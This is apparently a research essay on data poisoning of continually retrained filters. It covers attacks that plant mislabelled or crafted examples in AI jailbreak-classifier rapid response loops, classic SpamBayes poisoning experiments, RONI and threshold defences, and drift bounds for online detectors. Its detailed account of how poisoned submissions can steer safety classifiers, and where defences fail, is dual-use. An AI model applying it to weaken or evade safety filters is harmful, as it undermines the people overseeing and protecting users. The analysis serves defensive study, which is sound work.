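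The researchers also had the screening model cut out the suspicious part of a submission so that the loop could still use the rest. Of the cases it had caught, the model deleted everything in 35% and left traces of the attack in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions would be simpler. Losing 3.8% of the clean examples to false alarms would hardly matter if the loop had 300 examples of a strategy, but if it had only one, a false alarm would leave the filter unable to learn the attack until someone used it again.

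The second defence replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. It ignored the instructions in the poisoned submissions, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested it only on this target, and they did not report whether the new variants were as good at teaching the filter to recognise jailbreaks. There is some reason to think they were, because Peng and colleagues got their main results with variants from an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

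In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues called both defences "effective in mitigating" the attack. The later version omits that phrase and puts more weight on the objection that their poisoned submissions followed fixed, handwritten templates. They argue that an attacker who adapted to a defence would do better. This is plausible, because other researchers have used adaptive attacks to get past several detectors and SecAlign. But Huang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on either defence, so their results don't show how far one would raise the law result above 0%.

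An adaptive attacker would probably also find a private loop harder to study than a published model. Someone attacking a chatbot sees each answer at once and can try again, whereas an attacker targeting the expansion stage never sees the variants and may have to wait days for a new filter before learning whether anything worked. The attacker could practise on a public model, but would be relying on the private one failing in the same way.

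### Whether speed, generalization and resistance conflict

Huang and colleagues argue from their experiments that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation to new attacks, generalization strong enough to keep the filter useful for harmless requests, and resistance to manipulated training data. In their view, current designs favour the first two over the third.

The experiments support the second part of this argument better than the first. They show that one design with the first two properties lacked the third, but they do not prove that every such design must lack it. The SecAlign result is some evidence that a design can have all three, because changing the model that writes the variants removed the poison's effect in that test and would not obviously slow the loop.

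Speed seems the easiest of the three to reconcile with the others. According to Anthropic, a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. Automatic checks on a few hundred submissions would add little to that. Human review would add more, depending on how many examples people read and how likely they are to spot the poisoned ones.

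The conflict between generalization and resistance to poisoning is harder to avoid. A filter that can learn a whole strategy from one real example can also learn to block a whole format from a few dozen poisoned ones. Limiting the number of variants per submission would reduce both effects. With a limit of 40, a lone submission, poisoned or genuine, would supply 40 training examples instead of 1,000, but Peng and colleagues found that filters generally improved with more variants.

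An operator can partly avoid this conflict by checking the variants as well as the submissions. In the false-positive attacks, the poisoned examples were ordinary questions about law or programming, and a model that checked each variant for harm should recognise many of them as harmless. It might also have caught the request for a warning device. Huang and colleagues mention this kind of filtering but did not test it. They caution that a strict definition of a harmful variant could remove the diversity that makes expansion useful, or exclude some attacks.

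The operator could also add harmless examples to the training set. Huang and colleagues doubt that quantity alone would help, because half of their training set was already harmless and the broad attack still succeeded. They think harmless data might have to outnumber the poison by orders of magnitude, which could slow adaptation. But they didn't test harmless examples chosen to match the targeted feature. For example, a few hundred ordinary multiple-choice questions labelled "allowed" would directly contradict what the poison taught the classifier about that format. To choose such examples, the operator would have to notice the problem first or guess which formats or subjects an attacker might target.

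The evidence as a whole suggests that resisting poisoning requires discarding some submissions, running extra checks or accepting weaker generalization. It does not show that an operator who accepts these drawbacks must also give up fast adaptation.

### From the research copy to production systems

Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as deployed in production systems, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) supports a more limited claim, that Anthropic will sort newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and apply rapid response techniques, aiming to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. Synthetic expansion is one of those techniques. Anthropic learns of jailbreaks by monitoring conversations after the fact, paying outsiders to report them, and having contractors watch public forums and black markets. An outsider's text could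 in principle reach the expansion stage by any of these routes. Anthropic has not said publicly which model writes the variants, how many it writes for each jailbreak, or how the company checks them.

The research copy differed from a production system in ways that could matter. Its training set was small, and Anthropic's classifiers also learn from synthetic examples of allowed content. Huang and colleagues used Gemini because GPT and Claude refused to write jailbreak variants, but a developer could presumably use an internal model that would not refuse. They stopped training after the filter recognised at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks from each method but before that accuracy began to fall. They did not require the filter to pass a test on harmless requests, so a version that blocked every multiple-choice question could still have met their criteria.

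A real poisoner would also have to give up a working jailbreak, which may be valuable. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in its programme on chemical, biological and similar weapons. It now also invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters for review. Under the draft severity scale published with the invitation, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however clever it is. If Anthropic responds to severe cases first, a poisoner who wanted a quick response would need a severe jailbreak.

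Before publishing, Huang and colleagues notified the developers they thought the attack might affect. One of the lead authors is affiliated with both Anthropic and Princeton. No developer appears to have said publicly whether the attack works on its own retraining loop.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed system that handles the expansion stage differently. Its filter has 1.7 billion parameters and went through six rounds of updates. The system monitors live traffic for new jailbreaks and harmful topics that the filter doesn't cover. One AI agent writes matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples for each failure, a second screens them, and a third trains the new filter and decides what to do next. The harmless half of each pair could counter some false lessons of the kind Huang and colleagues planted.

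The second agent also uses the current filter to judge which examples are difficult, and concentrates training on those the filter gets wrong. This is efficient when the mistakes are genuine. But if a harmless question mislabeled "disallowed" got past the screening, the current filter would correctly allow it, and the loop would count that decision as an error. The loop could then give the poisoned example more weight than an ordinary one.

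## What one round of poisoned training did to a spam filter

Huang and colleagues got a filter to block harmless requests mainly by having harmless text labelled "disallowed". Attackers can also damage a classifier with correctly labelled messages. The clearest demonstration comes from SpamBayes, a free spam filter downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. SpamBayes counts words, so anyone can work out a poisoned message's effect by hand.

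### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word w a score:

P(w) = s(w) / [s(w) + h(w)]

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter records only whether a message contains a word, not how often. A word scores near 0 if it is much more common in legitimate mail and near 1 if it is much more common in spam.

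Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 5 of the spam messages. That is 2% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam, so the word's score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or 0.048. The filter therefore treats the word as good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word has now appeared in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.51.

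The same 101 messages affect common and rare words very differently:

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

SpamBayes then smooths each score by mixing it with a neutral value of 0.5. By default, the neutral value has the same weight as one training message, so it matters only for words the filter has rarely seen. Smoothing raises the score of the rare word in the last row from 0 to 0.25 before the attack, but the word still scores above 0.98 afterward.

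The filter judges a new message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using Fisher's method, a statistical test that treats each score as independent evidence. It does this once for spam and once for legitimate mail, then averages the two results into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

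The word that moved from 0.048 to 0.51 therefore drops out of the calculation, and messages containing it lose some evidence that they are legitimate. The rare word becomes strong evidence of spam. Ordinary mail contains many uncommon words, such as surnames and product names, so an attack that includes enough of them can raise a legitimate message's score above the threshold.

More careful labelling would not prevent this. The attack messages are unsolicited junk, so a careful reviewer would mark them as spam. The damage occurs because the filter treats every word in a spam message as some evidence of spam.

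### An attack on all legitimate mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested poisoning attacks on the SpamBayes filter using a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron with spam added. They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could control the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always trained on the attack messages as spam.

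In their indiscriminate attack, the researchers used messages containing the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They added 101 of these messages, or 1% of the total, to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) later compared several word lists at the same 1% poisoning rate. The 90,000 Usenet words caused the filter to misclassify 37% of legitimate mail. A list of 25,000 Usenet words reached 19%, slightly more than the 18% from an English dictionary with nearly four times as many entries, because the Usenet lists included slang and common misspellings. A simulated attack with every possible word, which nobody could send in practice, reached 96%.

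The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that at 2% of the messages, the attack using the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole clean training set, and the one using the dictionary contained 7 times as many. At 1%, either would have contained more than three times as many. The extra text let each message change tens of thousands of word scores at once, though it did not raise any single word's score further, since SpamBayes counts the messages containing a word.

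An operator could therefore limit how many words the filter learns from each message, as Mason (2008) suggested in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list soon after the study appeared. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the Enron-based collection had more than 5,000 words or other tokens. With a limit of 5,000, an attacker would need 18 messages to cover the 90,000-word list once, and about 1,800, or 15% of the training set, to cover it 101 times. Those messages would also raise each word's score less, because the score depends on the share of spam that contains the word. The word in the earlier example would reach 0.44 instead of 0.51.

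Nelson thought size limits would help only partly. The experiment's emails had lost many of their attachments, so real mail might be longer, and an attacker could choose words more efficiently. Each full copy of the 25,000-word list would need only five messages, or about 500 messages for all the copies.

### An attack on one expected message

The other attack tried to block a particular email that the victim had not yet received. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants a rival's bid for a contract to go to the spam folder. The company sends the victim spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. These messages can be much shorter than those in the indiscriminate attack, and they don't affect most other mail.

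The attack's success depended on how well the attacker could predict the words in the target email. In the 2008 experiment, the researchers added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 and tried to block 20 randomly chosen emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the target emails.

Nelson's later tests excluded very short emails and fixed the exact share of the target email's words that the attacker knew. The attack was stronger than it had appeared in the first experiment. When attack emails made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set and the attacker knew half of the target's words, the filter marked the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

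Predictable traffic matters for safety classifiers too. An outsider would struggle to guess what a person will type into a chatbot, but a business application may wrap every request in the same template. Someone who had used the application might already know much of the template.

Nelson also tested what happens when the attacker can get messages labelled as legitimate, as spammers have tried to do with false votes. The messages did not look like advertising, but they had the same headers as spam that the attacker planned to send later. When they made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified more than 80% of that later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. If users correctly labelled the messages as spam, the attack had much less effect, raising the share of ordinary spam that the filter missed or marked unsure to nearly 15%.

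### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains one small filter without a candidate message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on messages with known labels. If the candidate makes the filter much less accurate, RONI excludes that message from the training set.

In the first version, the researchers trained the filter on random samples of 20 messages, tested it on 50, and averaged the results over five trials. Every indiscriminate attack message made it misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages caused more than 4.4 additional errors. A cutoff between the two numbers caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

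Nelson's larger test used samples of 100 messages and based the cutoff on the effects of ordinary mail. RONI again caught every indiscriminate attack message, but it also rejected about 3% of the harmless candidates. A filter trained on the remaining mail correctly recognised 95% of legitimate messages, down from 98%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. Training on some ordinary messages had apparently made the filter less accurate.

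RONI was much less effective against the targeted attack. Each row below shows how often the targeted email still counted as legitimate when 1% of about 1,000 training messages were poisoned:

| Share of the email's words known to the attacker | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew the target email perfectly, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages, because the rest did too little visible harm. The test measures harm to mail the operator already has, while the attack targets an email that has not yet arrived.

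Later researchers found the same weakness outside spam filtering. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI on a detector for Android malware. The attacker added harmless apps that shared a few features with one malicious app, so that the detector would let the malicious one through. RONI often ran out of time, and in the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it caught none of the poison. A version that checks the effect on a chosen target repaired 15% of the attacks. But that version requires the defender to know the target in advance, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out.

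RONI has also performed poorly against some broad attacks. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) studied models that predict numbers and found that they sometimes did worse with RONI than with no defence. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adds that RONI's results depend on which samples the defender trains on, and that the original method gives no rule for choosing them.

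The more serious problem for a safety classifier may be that RONI can slow learning. Nelson warned that RONI might reject a new type of spam because it looked more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam. RONI could reject a jailbreak disguised as an ordinary request for the same reason, even though the classifier is retrained to learn from such examples.

Testing every example would also take a lot of computation. Nelson's version tested each candidate on three samples. For a training set of 6,000 examples, the size Huang and colleagues used, this would require 18,000 additional training runs. If each took 30 minutes, the low end of what Anthropic reported for creating a classifier, running them in sequence would take just over a year. Runs on small samples would be faster, but at one minute each they would still take twelve and a half days. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* estimated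 that its image classifier would need more than 50,000 training runs for each level of harm that RONI checked, and called this prohibitive for neural networks.

An operator could reduce the number of runs by testing examples in groups, such as all the synthetic variants of one captured attack. With 900 captured attacks and three samples, this would take 2,700 runs, or less than two days at a minute each. Testing in groups might also reveal poison whose effect is too small to measure in a single example. However, an attacker could spread the poison over many submissions, and the test would still miss harm to any kind of request missing from its samples.

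Some defences need less computation because they look for unusual examples without retraining. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that attackers can get around these as well. The researchers tested five common ways of removing outliers, including one that discards examples far from their nearest neighbours. The attack placed poisoned examples close together, so each had neighbours and looked normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the defences. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, so a real attacker would probably do less damage.

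### Moving the thresholds after an attack

Nelson and colleagues' second proposed defence, dynamic thresholds, leaves the poison in the training set. An indiscriminate attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If spam still scores higher, new thresholds might separate the two again.

The researchers trained SpamBayes on half of the available messages and scored the other half. They then set the two thresholds according to how many spam and legitimate messages fell on either side. Under the indiscriminate attack, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate share as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

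The method depends on the attack moving most scores in the same direction. A targeted attack raises one message's score relative to the rest, and a threshold high enough to spare that message would probably let spam through too. Resetting the threshold after each update, as Peng and colleagues do, can similarly keep the overall refusal rate steady while the filter refuses nearly every request of one kind.

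### Whether spammers really poisoned filters

Developers had argued about "Bayesian poisoning" for years before these experiments. Bayesian filters, such as SpamBayes, estimate from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while a company with a Bayesian product said it had little effect.

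Part of the disagreement came from the word "poisoning", which people also used for evasion. Many of the studies Graham-Cumming reviewed added innocent words to a spam message to get that message delivered. Random words worked badly, and in Graham-Cumming's own 2004 test only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. An attacker who could see which messages arrived did better, and found a small set of effective words after sending 10,000 messages to one person. Blocking remote images in email removed that feedback.

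Another 2004 study, by Wittel and Wu, got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words. SpamBayes developers objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information the filter normally uses. Pitt added in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* that continued training would soon make common words neutral or even "spammy" if spammers kept using them. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining, even on poisoned data, did stop this kind of evasion.

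Retraining was thus a sound answer to evasion, but it created the vulnerability that Nelson and colleagues later exploited. Once ordinary words count as signs of spam, padding a message with them no longer helps a spammer, and legitimate messages that contain them become more likely to be blocked. Stern, Mason and Shepherd had reported a similar effect in 2004. After they added common words to spam, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

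Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack on the training data of a filter that learned from all incoming mail, using its own verdicts as labels. The attack used spam messages whose bodies each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and called for more research.

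The 2008 experiments weaken the first half of that conclusion, because an attacker who wanted to block legitimate mail needed about a hundred very long messages rather than hundreds of thousands of short ones. The second half is better supported for indiscriminate attacks, which RONI and probably a limit on message length could reduce. It does not hold for targeted attacks, because none of these defences reliably stopped them.

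There is little evidence that spammers used either method on a large scale. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report on common words, had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. Between 2006 and 2010, Nelson's colleagues received some messages that were mostly unrelated words with no advertisement, which Nelson considered possible attacks on their filters. But nobody had observed enough of these messages to poison the filter of a large provider such as Gmail or Hotmail, and the senders' intentions are unknown.

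The best evidence of real attempts is of spammers casting false votes to try to change the labels on messages instead of the words in them. Voting may have been more useful to them because it could get their own mail delivered, whereas an attack that blocks legitimate mail helps a spammer only if people respond by turning the filter off.

### What carries over to language-model filters

The indiscriminate attack was strong because SpamBayes scores each word separately, so one message can make thousands of unrelated words look suspicious. A language model reads words in context and can learn that a medicine's name is harmless in one request and part of a dangerous plan in another. Huang and colleagues did find that, at 1% poisoning, a language-model filter learned false links between surface features and the label "unsafe", but it learned them from mislabelled harmless text.

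The damage is also easier to repair in a filter that counts words than in a neural network, where an operator can't simply subtract a training example. SpamBayes produces the same filter regardless of the order of its training messages, so an operator who identifies a poisoned message can remove its effect completely by subtracting it from the counts.

Targeted poisoning with correct labels also works on models that do not count words. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* also attacked a neural network that recognised handwritten digits or other small images, using slightly altered images that people should still label correctly. An average of 16 poisoned images made the network misclassify a chosen image in 70% of attempts, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 97% of its previous level. The attacker knew the model and its training data.

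The malware experiment suggests that automatic labelling would not stop such an attack either. The researchers altered harmless apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. When VirusTotal still rated the original app harmless, it also rated 89% of the altered versions harmless. An automatic labeller might likewise approve harmless conversations that an attacker had written to resemble a later disallowed request.

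## How far a filter can be moved over many updates

Most of the attacks described so far poison a classifier once. A classifier that retrains every week gives an attacker 52 attempts a year, and the attacker can check the result of each by sending a few test messages to the new version. The next batch of poison can then build on what the last one achieved. Moving the filter a long way in one update might take enough odd examples to be noticed, but moving it slightly each week might not.

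Whether the small moves add up depends on what else is in the training data, because clean examples pull the filter back. Researchers have worked out the limits on this movement mainly for models much simpler than a safety classifier. Many are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything too different from it.

### A one-dimensional model of drift

Suppose a detector reduces each message to a single number, x, and stores a centre, c, as its estimate of the average normal message. It accepts a message if x lies within a distance r of c. Each accepted message then moves the centre by

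η(x − c)

where η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. Clean messages average 0, so the centre starts there. The attacker wants the detector to accept a message that lies beyond r, and so has to drag the centre towards it. A fraction ν of all messages are the attacker's, and each one sits at c + r, the furthest point that the detector still accepts.

An attacker's message moves the centre outwards by ηr. A clean message moves it back by ηc on average. The expected step is therefore

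η[νr − (1 − ν)c]

The outward push stays the same, but the pull of the clean messages grows as the centre moves away from them. The two balance at

c = νr/(1 − ν)

which is 0.053r if the attacker supplies 5% of the messages and 0.43r at 30%. However long the attack goes on, the centre does not drift further on average. The learning rate affects only the speed. With η at 0.01 and ν at 5%, the centre covers half the distance to its limit in about 73 messages.

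This limit holds only while clean messages keep entering training. If they stop, every step is ηr, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the centre moves by r every 100 messages, without limit. Clean messages can drop out of training when nobody labels the messages the detector blocks. The attack itself can cause this, because as the centre moves, clean messages on the far side fall outside the accepted range and the detector no longer learns from them.

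The table shows where the centre settles in four cases. The last column assumes that clean messages are spread evenly between −r and r and that the detector trains only on those it accepts.

| Attacker's share | Attacker keeps sending messages at r | Attacker adapts, all clean messages enter training | Attacker adapts, rejected clean messages drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.053r | 0.11r |
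| 10% | 0.10r | 0.11r | 0.25r |
| 30% | 0.30r | 0.43r | No limit |
| 100% | r | No limit | No limit |

Adapting to each new version of the filter hardly helps an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic, but helps a lot at 30%. Leaving rejected messages out of the retraining data doubles the filter's drift at a 5% share and, above a 20% share, removes any limit on it.

The drift depends on the attacker's share of the training examples. In the earlier illustration of novelty-based selection, that share was 7.5%, enough for a drift of 0.081r if all clean examples enter training. A cap of one conversation per account would cut the drift to 0.0027r.

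### Bounds for centroid detectors

The same calculation holds in any number of dimensions. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves this for detectors that store the average of their training data and flag anything more than a fixed distance from it. Security researchers have used such detectors to find attacks in network traffic. The proofs assume an attacker who knows the detector's exact state at every moment and can add data but not change or delete any.

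How much an attacker can do depends first on whether the detector forgets. If it keeps all its data, each new message counts for less than the one before. With n initial messages and i messages from the attacker, the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only the latest n messages, or otherwise gives new data a constant weight, the centre moves by i/n radii. For a detector that starts with 1,000 messages and then receives nothing but poison, the attacker needs roughly:

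| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Keeping every message is much safer, but it also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating. Kloft and Laskov tried a compromise in which each new message replaces the stored message most similar to it, which keeps the stored set varied. In simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned messages. With high-dimensional data it moved even faster than under the simpler rule.

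Limiting the attacker's share worked better. If all clean messages enter training, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, as in the one-dimensional model. To deal with clean messages that drop out, Kloft and Laskov added a cap on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the operator reloads a safe earlier state and switches off updating for a while. With a cap of α, the limit becomes

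[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with a 5% share, a cap of 0.5% raises the limit only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

The researchers tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, partly because the researchers had given them the usual features of harmless requests. According to the formula, the attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the training data, depending on the attack. The researchers simulated one attack that should have required 15.2%, and it succeeded at 16% but failed at 14%.

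So how much a limit on total drift reassures us depends on how far the attacker needs to move the filter. If the filter already scores a disguised jailbreak just above the threshold, a small shift is enough to let it through. When applied to a safety classifier, the cap on false positives can also miss errors concentrated in one kind of request, because it uses an average over all traffic. Huang and colleagues poisoned one filter to block only programming tasks, and such a filter might stay under the cap if programming made up a small part of the traffic.

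### Raising the poison gradually

An attacker can also teach a detector to tolerate more variation. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. They used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic varied across the network's links, and flagged traffic that did not fit them.

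The simulated attacker controlled one hub. In the week before the planned flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of junk traffic along the target route, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. Junk that raised the route's average traffic by 4% doubled this rate, and junk that raised it by 10% brought the rate to 24%.

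The researchers then spread the poisoning over several weeks, a strategy they called "Boiling Frog". They increased traffic on the route by 5% a week for three weeks, which gave the later flood a 50% chance of escaping detection. If each increase built on the last, traffic ended up about 16% above its original level, but an operator comparing each week with the one before would have seen increases of only 5%. The team's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* adds that gradual attacks needed much less junk traffic than sudden ones and took only moderately longer.

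*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a more robust detector. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each deviation from the average, so a few very large swings can dominate the result. The new detector used a measure of spread on which extreme values have much less effect. Poisoning seriously distorted the ordinary detector's model but barely changed the robust one's, and the robust detector kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Methods like this limit the influence of any small group of unusual examples. They would need to be applied carefully to a safety classifier, because the first examples of a new jailbreak are also such a group.

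Gradual poisoning works better on some detectors than on others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as they run, and found them fairly robust to gradual poisoning.

### Where in the stream poison does most damage

Unlike anomaly detectors, which learn only what is normal, safety classifiers learn from examples of two classes, and the order in which the examples arrive can matter. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied the effect of this order on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The classifiers they studied adjust their weights after every example.

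"Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning" (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In the semi-online setting, only the final classifier matters, as when an operator trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. In the fully-online setting, the classifier is in use throughout training, and the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible during that time. A filter that retrains weekly partly fits both settings, since each release is the end of one training run and also one of many versions that users encounter.

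The attacker knew the whole stream of examples in advance and could alter a limited number of them. The researchers calculated how a small change to each example would affect the classifier's errors after all later updates, then changed the examples step by step in the most damaging direction. Checking every possible set of examples to alter would take too long, so they tried three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the most influence. The interval attack looks for the best run of consecutive examples to alter. The "teach-and-reinforce" attack alters a group of examples at the start to mistrain the classifier, then single examples at regular intervals to stop it from recovering.

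Wang and Chaudhuri tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including a spam dataset. Incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final classifier, and teach-and-reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream. The attacks were highly effective on every dataset except a simple synthetic one. They also did better than label flipping and poison designed for a fixed dataset.

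The best position for the poison depended on the learning rate. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by placing the poison near the end of the stream, because clean examples would have undone poison placed earlier. When the rate fell quickly, the best position was the start, because later examples changed the classifier too little to repair it. Classifiers with a quickly falling rate were also the most vulnerable overall. An operator who lowers the learning rate with each update to keep a mature filter stable could therefore lock in whatever the filter learned early on.

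Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging many recent versions of a classifier so that no short run of examples could determine the result, but they did not test this. A real attacker would know much less than the attacker in their study, who could see the entire future stream.

### When poisoning is fast, slow or impossible

In a follow-up, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked how quickly an attacker could turn a classifier into one of the attacker's choosing when the operator screens each example first. They again used a linear classifier, with weights θ. After an example with features x and label y (either +1 or −1), the weights become

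θ + ηyx / (1 + exp(yθ·x))

Each step points in the direction of yx, and the fraction changes only its size. To move the weights in a given direction, an attacker therefore needs examples for which yx points that way, and a defence works by keeping such examples out of the training data.

The simplest of the four defences limits the size of each example x. It never stops the attack, because an attacker can replace a few large examples with more small ones that point the same way. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so halving the distance to the target takes a roughly constant number of extra examples.

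Independent labelling, where a reviewer or a model supplies y, is potentially stronger because the attacker controls only x in the product yx. If some correctly labelled examples still point towards the target, and the attacker can make them as small as necessary, poisoning is fast. If all correctly labelled examples lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the target's direction, poisoning is impossible with any number of examples. In other cases, it can be fast, slow or impossible. This fits the earlier evidence that correct labels prevent some poisoning but not all.

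The other two defences compare each example with the average of its class. One rejects examples that are too far from that average in any direction. The second, the slab defence, limits only how far an example may be from that average along the line between the two class averages. Both defences allow fast poisoning if the limit is loose enough to accept an example with every feature at zero. They can make poisoning impossible if the limit is tight and the attacker's target would push the classes the wrong way.

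Wang and colleagues tested the three defences that did not need a labeller on four datasets, with attackers supplying 10% of the stream. The slab defence did best. In related tests that looked only at the final classifier, it could stay in the range where theory rules out an attack while admitting 70% to 80% of clean examples. Most defences worked best when they let through 70% or 90% of examples. Stricter limits discarded so much clean data that the classifier learned too slowly.

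These results depend on the class averages being calculated from an initial set of clean data that the attacker could not tamper with. A self-updating filter may not meet this condition. If an operator recalculated the averages from each week's traffic, an attacker could move them first and then send examples that the old limits would have rejected.

The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the defence. Wang and colleagues gave two extreme cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the easy case, each input is a single number whose sign determines the label. The classifier can learn the whole task from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of them. In the hard case, there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one of them. For every clean example of a particular feature, the classifier receives about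 1,000 poisoned examples, each of which can slightly shift its weights for all 10,000 features. The attacker has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

In experiments on a small medical dataset with nine features, the classifier soon recovered from poison. On film reviews, a harder task, an attacker could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Safety classification is probably more like the film review task, and some of its inputs are rare. A filter might see thousands of ordinary English questions for each one in a less common language, and clean English traffic might do little to correct what an attacker had taught it about the other language.

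### Steady drift and sudden failure

Drift can be hard to notice even when an operator measures accuracy after each update. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) uses a teacher-student model, common in learning theory, to show why. A "teacher" supplies correct labels for a "student" to learn from, and an attacker alters them in transit to pull the student towards a different target.

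The attacker in this model weighs progress towards the target against the cost of making large changes to the labels. Let s be the strength of the attack, which is high when changes are cheap. For a linear student that trains on very large batches, the researchers found that the student ends up at

s/(1 + s)

of the distance from the teacher to the target. Now suppose the target is a classifier that gets every answer wrong. At a strength of 0.9, the student has moved 47% of the way, but its scores still fall on the correct side of the threshold and its accuracy is 100%. At a strength of 1.1, it has moved 52% of the way and its accuracy is 0%. The classifier itself hardly differs between the two cases. Accuracy collapses because every score crosses the threshold at once.

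Real classifiers do not fail quite so abruptly, because some inputs lie closer to the threshold than others. Margiotta and colleagues still saw accuracy fall sharply when they attacked neural networks that sorted handwritten digits or pictures of cats and dogs. In two of the larger networks, only the last layer kept learning. An operator might get earlier warning from the average score of known jailbreaks than from the share of them that the filter catches.

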